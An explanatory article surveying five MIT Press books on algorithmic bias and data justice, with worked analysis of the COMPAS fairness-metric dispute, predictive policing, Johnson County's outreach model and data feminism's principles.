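# MIT Press books on algorithmic bias, fairness and data justice

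## The five books and the problem they address

Between 2018 and 2023, the MIT Press published five books on how data systems and artificial intelligence (AI) reproduce social inequality. The five authors come from journalism, city government, literary study and community organising, and they write for both general readers and scholars.

The first book is *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) by Meredith Broussard, a software developer and journalist who teaches at New York University. She argues that enthusiasm for computers has filled daily life with badly designed systems, and that behind it is technochauvinism, the belief that technological solutions are superior to others. Ben Green, who wrote *The Smart Enough City* (2019), was a data scientist for the City of Boston before he moved to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, according to Municipal World's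 *The smart enough city*. Green warns against seeing a city only through technology, and wants cities to use technology alongside other kinds of social change.

Two books followed in 2020. *Data Feminism* (D'Ignazio and Klein, 2020) treats data science as a form of power and examines it through intersectional feminism, which studies how sexism, racism, class and other forms of inequality combine. Catherine D'Ignazio works on data and urban planning at MIT, and Lauren Klein teaches English and quantitative methods at Emory University. *Design Justice* (Costanza-Chock, 2020) argues that supposedly universal design erases people who live under several kinds of oppression at once, and that those people should lead design. Sasha Costanza-Chock was also at MIT and active in a network of community designers.

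Three years later, Broussard (2023) returned to the subject in *More than a Glitch*, which argues that racism, sexism and ableism are part of how many systems work, so engineers who patch each failure as a one-off fault will miss the cause. According to American Scientist (2023), she had earlier criticized the enthusiasts and developers who misled the public while pursuing artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-like ability across all kinds of tasks.

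### How the books are connected

Green's book and *Data Feminism* appeared in the same series, Strong Ideas, which David Weinberger edits. Weinberger and Green also both had ties to the Berkman Klein Center, which made Weinberger a fellow in 2004 and still lists him as an affiliate. D'Ignazio and Klein credit Weinberger with first soliciting their book. They thank Green among the dozens of people who commented on the draft, and Costanza-Chock for reviewing the proposal and the manuscript. Costanza-Chock in turn thanks D'Ignazio, among others, for reading early chapters of *Design Justice*. That book appeared in Sandra Braman's Information Policy series, but Gita Manaktala of the MIT Press worked on both it and *Data Feminism*, and Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of race and technology, read drafts of both. Broussard is not named in either book's acknowledgments.

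Some of the same people were involved in both *Data Feminism* and *Design Justice* before publication, so where the two books agree, their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Strong Ideas is a hybrid series in which the press sells the printed book and also releases a free digital edition. MIT Libraries paid for the free edition of *Data Feminism* and, according to the publisher's description, that of Green's book. The free edition of *Design Justice* was funded by Knowledge Unlatched, which pools library money to open up scholarly books, and the press's own Frank Urbanowski Memorial Fund. Broussard's two books seem to have no open edition. The Wentworth Institute of Technology library, for example, restricts its e-book of *More than a Glitch* to its own users. The press started a wider open access scheme, Direct to Open, in March 2021, but describes it in *MIT Reports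 to the President 2020–2021* as a model for scholarly monographs and edited collections, which would exclude trade books.

D'Ignazio and Klein also opened the review of *Data Feminism* to the public. D'Ignazio (2018) announced the book on the nettime mailing list in November and invited anyone to comment on the first draft on PubPub, an online publishing platform, until 7 January 2019. Five scholars served as official reviewers and commented in public view. The web edition of the finished book has 508 reader discussions, including 304 on the introduction and first chapter and two on the conclusion. These figures don't show how many people read or downloaded the book.

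The press has other books on the subject, including Wendy Chun's *Discriminating Data*; Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*; D'Ignazio's *Counting Feminicide* (2024); and Klein's *Data by Design*, which the bookseller Bokus lists for 2026.

### What counts as bias, and what counts as justice

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically treats some groups of people worse or is less accurate for them. A small example, from Broussard, is a soap dispenser that does not register dark skin. Researchers detect bias with fairness metrics, which are statistical tests of whether a system treats groups equally, such as whether its false positive rate is the same for each group.

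Advocates of data justice judge data systems not only by their accuracy or statistical fairness but also by whether they reduce or entrench unequal power. A face recognition system could pass a fairness test by being equally accurate for everyone, and an advocate of data justice would still object if the police used it only in one poor neighbourhood. Data Smart Schools' *Data feminism introductory thoughts* (2019) treats D'Ignazio and Klein's approach as a related attempt to turn the debate toward structural power and oppression.

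All five books belong to AI ethics, a field of research and advocacy that focuses on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems in use. The field of AI safety focuses instead on keeping increasingly capable AI under control and preventing catastrophe. People in the two fields have argued over which harms deserve attention first.

### COMPAS and the clash between fairness metrics

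The best-known dispute over fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that Northpointe sold to American courts and jails to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most people answered a questionnaire when they entered jail. The software turned their answers into scores for low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10) risk, which the county used mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, maintains in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 inputs critics attribute to the tool record a person's needs and are not used to predict risk.

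In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested the scores against what the defendants went on to do. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the method. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those from before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. (In a sample of 400 they found wrong matches in 3.75% of cases.) They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They also treated a medium score as a warning flag along with a high one, because Northpointe's own guide told agencies that both draw more interest from supervisors than a low score does. That left 7,214 people with two full years of records. For the two largest groups the results were these:

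| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a flag (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders without a flag (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did, white defendants were far more likely to have received a low score. Tightening the flag, which some critics thought too loose, does not remove the disparity. When the reporters counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high score.

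Northpointe answered that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. Roughly the same share of flagged defendants in each group reoffended, so a judge could take a flag to mean the same risk whichever group the defendant belonged to. This is called predictive parity. A closely related test, calibration, requires each score to correspond to the same risk in both groups, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately meets that test too. ProPublica replied that Northpointe was describing the test from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to defendants, especially those the tool wrongly marks as future criminals.

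According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), both sides were right because they had measured different things, and the two measures cannot both be equal across groups when base rates differ.

Suppose a tool that satisfies Northpointe's test is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 40% of the reoffenders. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. There are 500 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them and 300 people in total, so it flags 120 wrongly. There are 700 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is about 17%. A flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group, but a non-reoffender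 is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

The designer can repair this inequality, but every repair creates another. One option is to flag fewer people in the first group until its false positive rate also falls to 17%. If a flag is still to mean a 60% risk, the tool can then catch only about 129 of that group's 500 reoffenders, so it misses 74% of them, compared with 40% in the second group. Another option is to give both groups the same error rates, with 40% false positives and 40% misses. The tool then flags 460 people in the second group, of whom 180 reoffend, so a flag there means a 39% risk instead of 60%.

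Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the general case from one equation. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate must differ between them. The exceptions are tools that never flag anyone wrongly or never catch anyone. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores at about the same time. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan with the broadest version: when base rates differ, a tool can have at most one of calibration, equal error rates and equal shares of flagged people.

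### How far the proof reaches

The proof rules out exact equality but not approximate equality. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2023 empirical study in which allowing small violations made it possible to roughly satisfy several metrics together, and more easily with better models. Another approach is to relax the assumption that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that if people change their conduct in response to the rule, some rules satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates. The first approach looks unpromising in Broward County, where COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly only 61% of the time and the gap in false positive rates was over 20 percentage points.

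A more basic objection is that unequal false positive rates are not evidence of bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who rejects them as a measure of racial bias and says most other researchers do not use them either. The invented example shows why someone might think so, since the two groups in it differ only in the number of reoffenders. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "bias", but it does less to answer the underlying complaint that people who would not have reoffended suffer for the tool's mistakes, and that in Broward County these people were disproportionately Black.

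*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset. This raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% after a simple correction. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore probably too high. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its charge.

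Correcting the dataset does not solve a deeper problem with the base rates, which is that they measure arrests rather than crimes committed. ProPublica mentions a study of a different risk score that raised the suspicion that bias within the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, then part of the 12-point difference between the groups comes from policing, and a tool that predicts arrests equally well for everyone will carry that difference into decisions about bail. The Broward records cannot show how much of the difference comes from policing.

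The effect of an error depends on what the court does with the flag. Chouldechova imagines a rule that gives flagged defendants the longer of two penalties and everyone else the shorter. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the gap in average penalty between the two groups is then the difference between the penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With Broward's rates and penalties a year apart, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about eleven weeks more, on average, than their white counterparts. If a flag led to drug treatment or help with finding work instead, these Black defendants would receive more help, on average, than their white counterparts.

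Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the five books start from roughly this view. Broussard gives a chapter of *More than a Glitch* to machine fairness and the justice system. Green writes about police forces that use algorithms to justify racist practices, and D'Ignazio and Klein ask whose interests a data system serves before they ask how accurate it is. ProPublica and Northpointe argued over which errors are acceptable in a risk score, while the books first ask whether a court should use such a tool at all.

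## Broussard and Green on the limits of technical solutions

Broussard and Green both built software before they criticised its overuse, and neither wants to do without it. They object to institutions that buy a system before working out what the problem is.

### Technochauvinism and the missing textbooks

Broussard coined the word "technochauvinism" in *Artificial Unintelligence*. In *Meredith Broussard*, Damiani introduces a podcast interview with her by defining it as the belief that technology is always the best or only solution to social problems. Hardly anyone would admit to believing that. Broussard herself gave a weaker definition when talking to Vo in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, calling it a kind of bias in favour of technological solutions. This bias is easier to find in practice, since a school district can buy software without asking what else the money could do,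 even if nobody there has a general theory of technology.

The book also separates two things that people call AI. General AI is the thinking machine of films, which could think about any subject. Narrow AI is a set of mathematical methods that find patterns in existing data and use them to make a particular kind of prediction. Broussard argued in 2018 that only the narrow kind existed, and that people who confuse the two credit a statistical model with judgement. The distinction has aged, because a single language model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, so "narrow" no longer describes the range of what one system does. The model still consists of mathematical patterns in data, but a buyer can infer very little from that about what it can do.

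One of Broussard's projects shows what she thinks computers are good for. She had trouble helping her son with his schoolwork in Philadelphia, because many answers seemed correct but only one would get full credit. The companies behind the standardised tests also sold textbooks, and she suspected that pupils without the right books had little chance of giving the expected answers. She wrote a program to check whether schools had them. For each school, it compared the number of pupils and the books the curriculum required with the copies in the district's inventory.

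The average school had 27% of the books it needed in 2012–13. Tilden Middle School had 42 copies of the reading textbook for its 117 eighth-graders, who averaged 29.4% on the state reading test, compared with 57.9% across the district. These figures can't show that the missing books caused the low scores, since a school short of books is usually short of other things too.

The program could only compare one record with another, and the records were poor. Staff had to count books by hand and type in the totals, and Broussard learned how unreliable the totals were by visiting schools and talking to staff. The district already had inventory software, but it lacked money and staff with time to count. In 2012–13 it gave middle schools about $30 per pupil for books in all subjects, roughly a quarter of the price of that one reading textbook. Her program was good at finding likely shortages, but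 improving it would not have given schools the money to fix them.

### Tech goggles and predictive policing

Green's concept of tech goggles closely resembles technochauvinism. Green writes that tech goggles rest on two beliefs: that technology provides neutral and optimal solutions to social problems, and that it is the main way societies change. He also describes how the mindset spreads, a process he calls the tech goggles cycle. People first come to see an issue as a technology problem. Governments and companies then adopt technology built on that view. Finally, behaviour and policy adjust to the technology, and alternatives become harder to imagine.

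Green takes a historical example from the political scientist James C. Scott, who describes how German officials managed forests for timber. To get more of it, they learned to calculate the yield of each tree, then replaced mixed forest with ordered rows that were easier to measure. Yields rose sharply, other countries copied the method, and people began to think of nature as a stock of resources. After a generation or two of trees, production collapsed because the foresters had cleared away the plants and animals that kept the soil fertile.

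Green's main modern case is predictive policing. PredPol, the best-known product, used past crime reports to mark the 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where crime was most likely during an officer's shift. The idea had some support. As The Markup (2021) recounts, American police had sent extra patrols to crime "hot spots" since the 1990s, and researchers found that this reduced crime without necessarily moving it elsewhere, though a federal judge later condemned some of the tactics. In trials that PredPol's developers ran with police in Los Angeles and Kent, the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as an analyst did, and patrols that followed its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. The developers had a commercial interest in that result, but it is evidence that the forecasts had some value.

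Green's main objection would hold even if the crime forecasts were excellent. In StateScoop's *'Smart city' technology alone cannot solve social problems, author argues* (2019), he asks why a city that knows where crime will occur should only send police to catch offenders, when it could send social services. The choice to send police is built into PredPol's design before a police department buys the software.

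Green also argues that the software makes biased policing worse. According to the Eticas Foundation, minor offences dominate the data, so the model sends officers to the working-class and minority neighbourhoods where police record most of them. The officers then record more offences there, which seems to confirm the forecast. The strength of this loop depends on the crime. Police usually record a burglary because a victim reports it, but they record drug offences mostly when they go looking for them. Harvard Magazine's *Cities Too Smart for Their Own Good* names Oakland among the cities where Green sees the problem, but the best-known Oakland evidence is a simulation using drug crimes, which PredPol said it did not forecast.

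Real forecasts became available in 2021, when The Markup and Gizmodo analysed those for more than three dozen police departments. The Markup's data sheet for one Illinois city, *Elgin, Ill*, reports that the software targeted the areas with the most poor residents and people of colour, especially those with public housing. This shows who bore the extra policing, but not whether the forecasts were wrong. In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and fewer than 100 matched a crime that someone later reported. Any forecast for a small area and a single shift will usually miss, so a fair test would also need an analyst's hit rate for the same areas. Still, with a hit rate under half a percent, a forecast gave an officer very little reason to expect a crime.

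Chicago's police tried to predict who would be involved in crime instead of where it would happen. Broussard tells the story of Robert McDaniel, whom the department's software identified as likely to be involved in a shooting, without specifying whether he would shoot or be shot. Police and social workers came to see him. According to American Scientist, the attention led people to suspect that he was an informant, and he was the victim of two shootings, which the police took as proof that the software worked.

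Police no longer use many of these tools. Kent police suspended PredPol in 2018. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles dropped it in spring 2020 after years of local resistance, and Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing that June. The Los Angeles police chief blamed his city's decision on the pandemic's effect on his budget. Chicago had retired its list of people by then. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, another police technology company, took over parts of the business.

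The idea has outlasted the product. *Infrastructure shortcuts* describes the EU as considering a complete ban, but the law the EU passed is narrower. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a particular person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover crime maps. In August 2025, the British government announced plans for an AI crime map.

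### Johnson County as a better model

Green offers Johnson County, a mostly suburban part of Kansas with about 575,000 residents, as an alternative. Its mental health workers already went out with police and ambulance crews, but they could not see when someone was also turning up elsewhere in the system. In *Connecting the Dots for Better Outcomes*, Bauman (2017) describes how he and his colleagues combined the county's ambulance, mental health and criminal justice records. They then trained a model to rank people by their risk of returning to jail within a year, so that social workers could reach them first.

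The team tested the model on a final year of data that they had not used to train it. Of the 4,100 people who had dealt with both the mental health and criminal justice systems, about 10% went to jail that year. The county expected to be able to help 200 people. If it had picked them at random, about 20 would have been people who went to jail. A simple rule based on whether someone had been in jail in the previous year and how often they came into contact with public services would have found about 80. The full model, with 252 variables and 100 decision trees, found 102.

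So most of the improvement came from two questions that a social worker could answer without machine learning. This fits Green's view that good programmes often need only simple analysis. He proposes a "limited tech test" for cities: if they could get the same outcome without the technology, would it still be innovative and desirable? Johnson County's programme passes, because helping people with mental illness is worth doing however the county finds them. But the test depends on what its user already wants, so a police chief who thinks more patrols are desirable could conclude that PredPol passes too.

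The model's accuracy also did not prove that the outreach would work. Johnson County later reported that residents who screened positive for serious mental illness in jail, and received outreach, returned less often over the following year than people from neighbouring counties who received none. That result is encouraging, but it tests screening and outreach rather than the model, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Green's own warnings about surveillance should also apply to the combined records, because a list of mentally ill people likely to return to jail helps them only while social workers control how it is used.

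His other favourite, Columbus, Ohio, did less well. Green praised the city for planning driverless shuttles and connected buses in its poorest neighbourhoods, but the shuttle in Linden stopped carrying passengers within weeks of its 2020 launch, after a rider fell. A city can apparently start from a real social need and still choose a technology that isn't ready. In Spacing's *Book Review* (2019), an architect recommends the book to anyone on a city payroll but wants a sequel with answers from urban planners and designers. Green thinks cities have not learned the lesson. Hindi (2025) quotes him as saying that mayors' talk about AI makes him feel he is "living in 2016 again".

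### Formal and substantive fairness

Johnson County is also relevant to Green's answer to the conflict between fairness metrics that COMPAS exposed. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that the conflict seems inescapable because researchers look only at the moment of decision. He calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness. Researchers who follow it either choose one metric, usually Northpointe's, or try to balance several.

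Green objects to both by imagining a risk tool that never makes a mistake. With no false positives or false negatives, it would satisfy both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's. But Black defendants in the United States reoffend at higher rates, which Green attributes to the effects of discrimination on people's lives and not merely to biased arrest records. Relying on the tool would therefore still send a larger share of them to jail before trial, punishing them for conditions that others had imposed on them.

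Substantive algorithmic fairness means asking whether using an algorithm would reduce social hierarchy, and what could be changed before and after the decision it informs. Governments can reduce the disparities that produce different base rates, and they can make an unfavourable result less harmful. Green illustrates this with college admissions, where arguments about affirmative action seem unwinnable as long as schools are unequal and a degree is the surest route to a comfortable life. Better-funded schools would narrow the gap between applicants, and good careers without a degree would make rejection matter less. In criminal justice, offering people help instead of detaining them also makes an unfavourable result less harmful.

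"Escaping" is too strong a word for what Green's argument achieves. The impossibility theorem still applies to a judge who has to rule this week with base rates as they are, and someone must still choose whom to flag. Green shows that policy decisions partly determine how much harm an imperfect choice does.

### Why "glitch" is the wrong word

Broussard reaches a similar view in *More than a Glitch*, beginning with the example of children dividing a cookie. Two equal halves are mathematically fair, but the children may prefer a bargain in which one takes the bigger piece and the other gets something else. She argues that computers can calculate only mathematical fairness.

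Meredith Broussard defines a glitch as "a temporary blip". Sim (2024), in *Meredith Broussard, More Than a Glitch*, explains that she rejects the word because designers build bias into systems from the outset, so a quick repair will not remove it. One of the book's examples is the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. Its organisers could not hold exams in 2020, so they used a model to assign grades from data on the students and their schools. Isabel Castañeda, who was fluent in Spanish but attended a school with a weak record, received a failing grade in Spanish.

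The software had worked as designed, and its designers had followed standard practice. A school's past results do help predict its students' grades on average. But the model was bound to underrate strong students at weak schools, and the designers could have known this before they released any grades.

Some biased systems can be fixed individually. The National Football League's formula for compensating players with brain injuries used race in a way that lowered payments to Black players, and the league removed race from the formula after a court fight. American Scientist presents this as the kind of individual fix that Broussard finds inadequate. The change was still worth making, but the stronger version of her claim is that the next formula is likely to have a similar fault, because its designers will draw on the same assumptions and data.

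Broussard's main remedy is algorithmic auditing, which means examining a system for bias, for instance by comparing its errors across groups and across combinations of traits such as race and gender. A company can audit its own system, or journalists and watchdogs can audit it from outside, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI*, Broussard says she is very optimistic about the method. She has worked with an auditing company, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, on a system for automating audits. She also wants more public-interest technology, meaning technical work that starts from the public good, in which she includes investigative journalism.

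This remedy is in some tension with her title, since an audit finds faults one system at a time. An auditor can also measure every fairness metric without learning which should take priority. Broussard responds partly by ruling out some uses altogether. She opposes face recognition in policing however accurate it becomes, because she thinks more technology in overpoliced neighbourhoods will do harm.

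Balakrishnan's *More Than a Glitch ft. Meredith Broussard* makes the more serious complaint that Broussard attacks an ideology and says too little about money. Automating judgement is very profitable, so companies will go on selling it after critics refute the idea that it is objective. He also wanted more on other ways of making software, including juries of community members. American Scientist's reviewer, who specialises in disability and technology, found the disability chapter the weakest and distrusted its praise for design thinking, a method that relies on designers' empathy. The reviewer writes that designers often pity disabled people when they would do better to talk to them.

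### The mammogram experiment

In the book's most personal chapter, Broussard recounts how, during her treatment for breast cancer, she noticed a line in her medical records stating that an AI had read one of her scans. After she recovered, she decided to run her own mammograms through an open-source detection model. She could not get the images in a usable form from her health portal, so she had to buy a CD reader to get them onto her computer. She later discovered that one of her neighbours had created the model.

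The AI flagged Broussard's cancer by drawing a circle around an "area of concern" on a single flat image and returning a score between zero and one. The score was not a percentage chance of cancer, and the model gave no explanation and did not use her medical history. Broussard realised that she had expected something closer to a doctor's diagnosis. Her surgeon told her that the AI had been unnecessary because doctors already had a clear reading.

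The experiment is useful for showing what such a tool produces and how hard it is for a patient to try one, but it can't measure accuracy. One correct answer out of one is statistically compatible with a model that finds anywhere from 3% to 100% of cancers. Broussard also didn't test any scans from healthy women, so a model that circled something on every image would have done equally well.

### How Broussard's forecasts have fared

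Large trials have since tested AI cancer detection in ways Broussard could not. In June 2023 she told Vo that such AI had existed since the 1990s and still was not good enough to replace doctors, and that radiologists would keep their jobs for the foreseeable future. The first results of the Swedish MASAI trial appeared two months later. The trial had randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read only the riskiest while one read the rest.

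In the trial's 2025 results, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False positives barely rose, from 1.4% to 1.5%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the January 2026 results matter more. They cover cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that screening had missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. A German study of about 460,000 women also found more cancers with AI, though radiologists there could choose when to use it.

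In the Swedish trial, AI replaced the second reader for most women, and screening improved. A radiologist still read every scan, so Broussard was literally right that AI can't replace doctors, but whether it could do so was a poor test of its value.

Broussard was more clearly wrong about cars. In "This Car Won't Drive Itself", a chapter of *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), she doubted that self-driving cars would cope safely with ordinary streets. By early 2026 Waymo was selling more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in several American cities. Its researchers have reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The cars drive themselves, but only in areas Waymo has prepared for, and remote staff advise them when they get stuck.

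Also in June 2023, Broussard said she was willing to believe that large language models were useful for something, but added, "What that is, I don't know yet." She found them fun for the first 20 minutes. Programmers were already using them, and by 2026 the models wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Broussard also explained that a model's knowledge stops at a fixed date, but this was already becoming outdated, and The Markup's editors added a note that ChatGPT was getting access to a search engine.

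Broussard's three judgements all erred in the same direction, which is a reason to discount her next one, but her argument about bias mostly doesn't depend on them. The Baccalaureate model would have treated Castañeda unfairly even if it had been the best available predictor of grades, and Green makes the same point about the courts with his example of a perfect risk tool. Better systems do weaken Broussard's case where it relies on poor performance, as when she complains that face recognition is far less effective than police imagine. But a system that performs better on average may still work less well for some people. The Swedish trial did not record women's race or ethnicity, so it cannot answer the question about bias that Broussard asked when she found the note in her chart.

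## Data Feminism and Design Justice on power

Broussard and Green mostly criticise institutions that turn to technology too soon. *Data Feminism* and *Design Justice*, both published in 2020, address the earlier question of who decides what a society builds and counts. Both draw their answer from Black feminist thought, particularly two of its ideas.

### Intersectionality and the matrix of domination

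The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the word "intersectionality" in a 1989 article on employment law. In one case she discussed, Black women sued General Motors. The court found no discrimination against women, because the company hired white women, and too little evidence of discrimination against Black people, because it hired Black men for the production line. The court considered sex and race separately, so it could not recognize discrimination specifically against Black women. Intersectional feminists argue that most analysis of inequality makes the same mistake.

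Software tests can miss failures that affect people who are underrepresented in the test data. D'Ignazio and Klein recount that Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that face-analysis software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She then examined the datasets that developers used for testing and found that dark-skinned women made up only 4% of the faces in one of them. A system could fail on all of these women and still score 96%. When Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems, they found that darker-skinned women were up to 44 times as likely as lighter-skinned men to be misclassified.

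The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins proposed the matrix of domination in 1990 as a model of how racism, sexism, class and other systems of oppression interlock. D'Ignazio and Klein adopt her four domains and illustrate them with voting in the United States. The structural domain consists of laws, such as the one that once reserved the vote for male citizens. In the disciplinary domain, officials manage inequality without mentioning it, through procedures such as literacy tests and purges of the voter roll. The hegemonic domain is culture, including a pamphlet from the 1910s that told women they didn't need a ballot to clean a sink. The interpersonal domain is individual experience, such as losing half a day's pay to stand in line at a polling station.

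Costanza-Chock puts more weight on another of Collins's points, that everyone receives some mixture of penalty and privilege. In *Design Justice* they describe themself as advantaged by being white and employed at MIT, and disadvantaged by being transgender.

The model helps researchers decide where to look, but it can't measure how much each domain contributes to a particular gap. D'Ignazio and Klein sometimes expect too much of it. For example, they name "the matrix of domination" three times in a row as the root cause of recurring problems in data and algorithms.

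### The seven principles of data feminism

D'Ignazio and Klein give each of their seven main chapters a principle. For someone who works with data, the principles amount to these instructions:

1. Examine power: ask who does the work, whose goals it serves, who benefits, and whom it overlooks or harms.
2. Challenge power: use data against unjust arrangements, for example by collecting figures that officials have neglected or by auditing an algorithm.
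3. Elevate emotion and embodiment: treat what people know from living through something as knowledge.
4. Rethink binaries and hierarchies: question the categories before counting, starting with forms that offer only two genders.
5. Embrace pluralism: combine several perspectives, giving priority to local, Indigenous and first-hand knowledge.
6. Consider context: find out how a dataset came about, and under what unequal conditions, before analysing it.
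7. Make labour visible: credit everyone who worked on the data, including the people who labelled it.

A careful statistician with no interest in feminism would accept much of this, especially the advice about context. The word "priority" in the principle on pluralism is more contentious. D'Ignazio and Klein defend it by citing what they call the privilege hazard, meaning that people whom a system serves well are badly placed to notice where it fails others. Buolamwini's mask is good evidence of this hazard. But it is a better argument for including people like her than for ranking their knowledge above everyone else's, and Collins herself wrote that "no one group has a clear angle of vision".

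### From fairness to equity

The book's second chapter, *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, compares two maps of Detroit. On the first, from 1939, the Board of Commerce and federal loan officials coloured red the neighbourhoods where they considered lending risky, including every Black neighbourhood. Gwendolyn Warren, a local organiser, made the second in 1971 with young Black residents and white academic geographers to show where commuters had run over Black children. At one street corner, white drivers had killed six children in six months. Nobody published such figures, so Warren cultivated political contacts who could get them from the police. The maps use much the same cartographic techniques, and D'Ignazio and Klein judge them by who made them and whose interests they served.

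*Data Feminism* then sets out six pairs of concepts. It argues that the first concept in each pair "secures" existing power by blaming individuals or technical faults, while the second challenges power by addressing its structure. The book would replace ethics with justice, bias with oppression, fairness with equity, accountability with co-liberation, transparency with reflexivity, and understanding algorithms with understanding history, culture and context. Co-liberation means that privileged people also work for their own freedom when they help end an injustice. Reflexivity means taking responsibility for one's own position in the matrix of domination.

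The contrast between fairness and equity is the most practical of these. Fairness as equal treatment starts from the present, so whoever is ahead now stays ahead. Equity takes the past into account and may require unequal treatment to correct for it. D'Ignazio and Klein borrow an example from Costanza-Chock, who imagines college admissions that make up for earlier exclusion. MIT kept women out for decades, so an equitable entering class there might now be 90% women and people of colour.

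The example also shows that pursuing equity still requires the kind of choice that critics of COMPAS had to make. Someone has to decide how far back to look and how quickly to correct the balance, and the women who would gain a place are not the ones MIT turned away. D'Ignazio and Klein concede that equity is harder to model than equality.

The claim that the concept of bias secures power is also too strong. D'Ignazio and Klein themselves report that ProPublica's story on COMPAS, which rested on unequal error rates, prompted a New York City council member to propose the first American legal measure against algorithmic discrimination. The measure passed in 2018, though it led only to a task force. Elsewhere in the chapter, they make the more defensible claim that work on bias is sometimes necessary but cannot by itself address root causes.

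### The feminicide classifier

D'Ignazio later applied these ideas to machine learning, working with activists across the Americas who record feminicides, the gender-related killings of women and girls. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) describes how the group decided to build a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, to save the activists work by finding news articles about these killings. The obvious next step was to automate the whole process.

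The activists refused because a classifier has to learn from some definition of feminicide, and they did not think any single definition could cover every case. They also regarded the work itself as memory justice, a way to honour the women who had died so that people would not forget them. People therefore remain responsible for the record, and the software helps them find articles.

A current language model could apply a separate written definition for each country, which weakens the objection about definitions. It doesn't address the objection about memory, because an activist who no longer reads about a woman's death is no longer remembering her, however accurate the database is. An engineer working alone would probably have treated the reading as work to eliminate.

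Klein and D'Ignazio report that human rights groups around the world have adopted the tool, and they say that the many tools made without consultation lack users. That contrast is unconvincing because PredPol had plenty of users, though they were police departments and not the people living in the boxes on its maps. Consultation matters most when the customer and the person affected are different people, since the market alone won't correct the design.

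### An audit of the book's own citations

D'Ignazio and Klein also applied their principles to their own book. They set targets for whom it would cite, then published the results for both the draft they opened to public review and the copyedited manuscript.

| Measure | Target | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist scholarship by people of colour | 75% | 36% | 32% |
| Projects led by people of colour | 75% | 49% | 42% |
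| Citations and examples from women and nonbinary people | 75% | 67% | 62% |
| Projects from the Global South | 30% | 8.5% | 7% |
| Projects from outside universities | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Projects that feature people directly affected | 50% | 49% | 34% |

All six figures fell during revision, and only the one for projects outside universities met its target. Results were better against the targets for individual chapters. Three of the ten draft chapters included a transgender example or theorist, and all nine chapters in the final version did.

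The share of references to work by people of colour fell because reviewers asked for more citations, and D'Ignazio and Klein added scholars they already knew. These references rose from 92 to 243, while references to work by white people rose from 136 to 475. D'Ignazio and Klein didn't recalculate the shares until they had finished revising, when it was too late to rebalance them. They compare what happened to their concept of privilege hazard.

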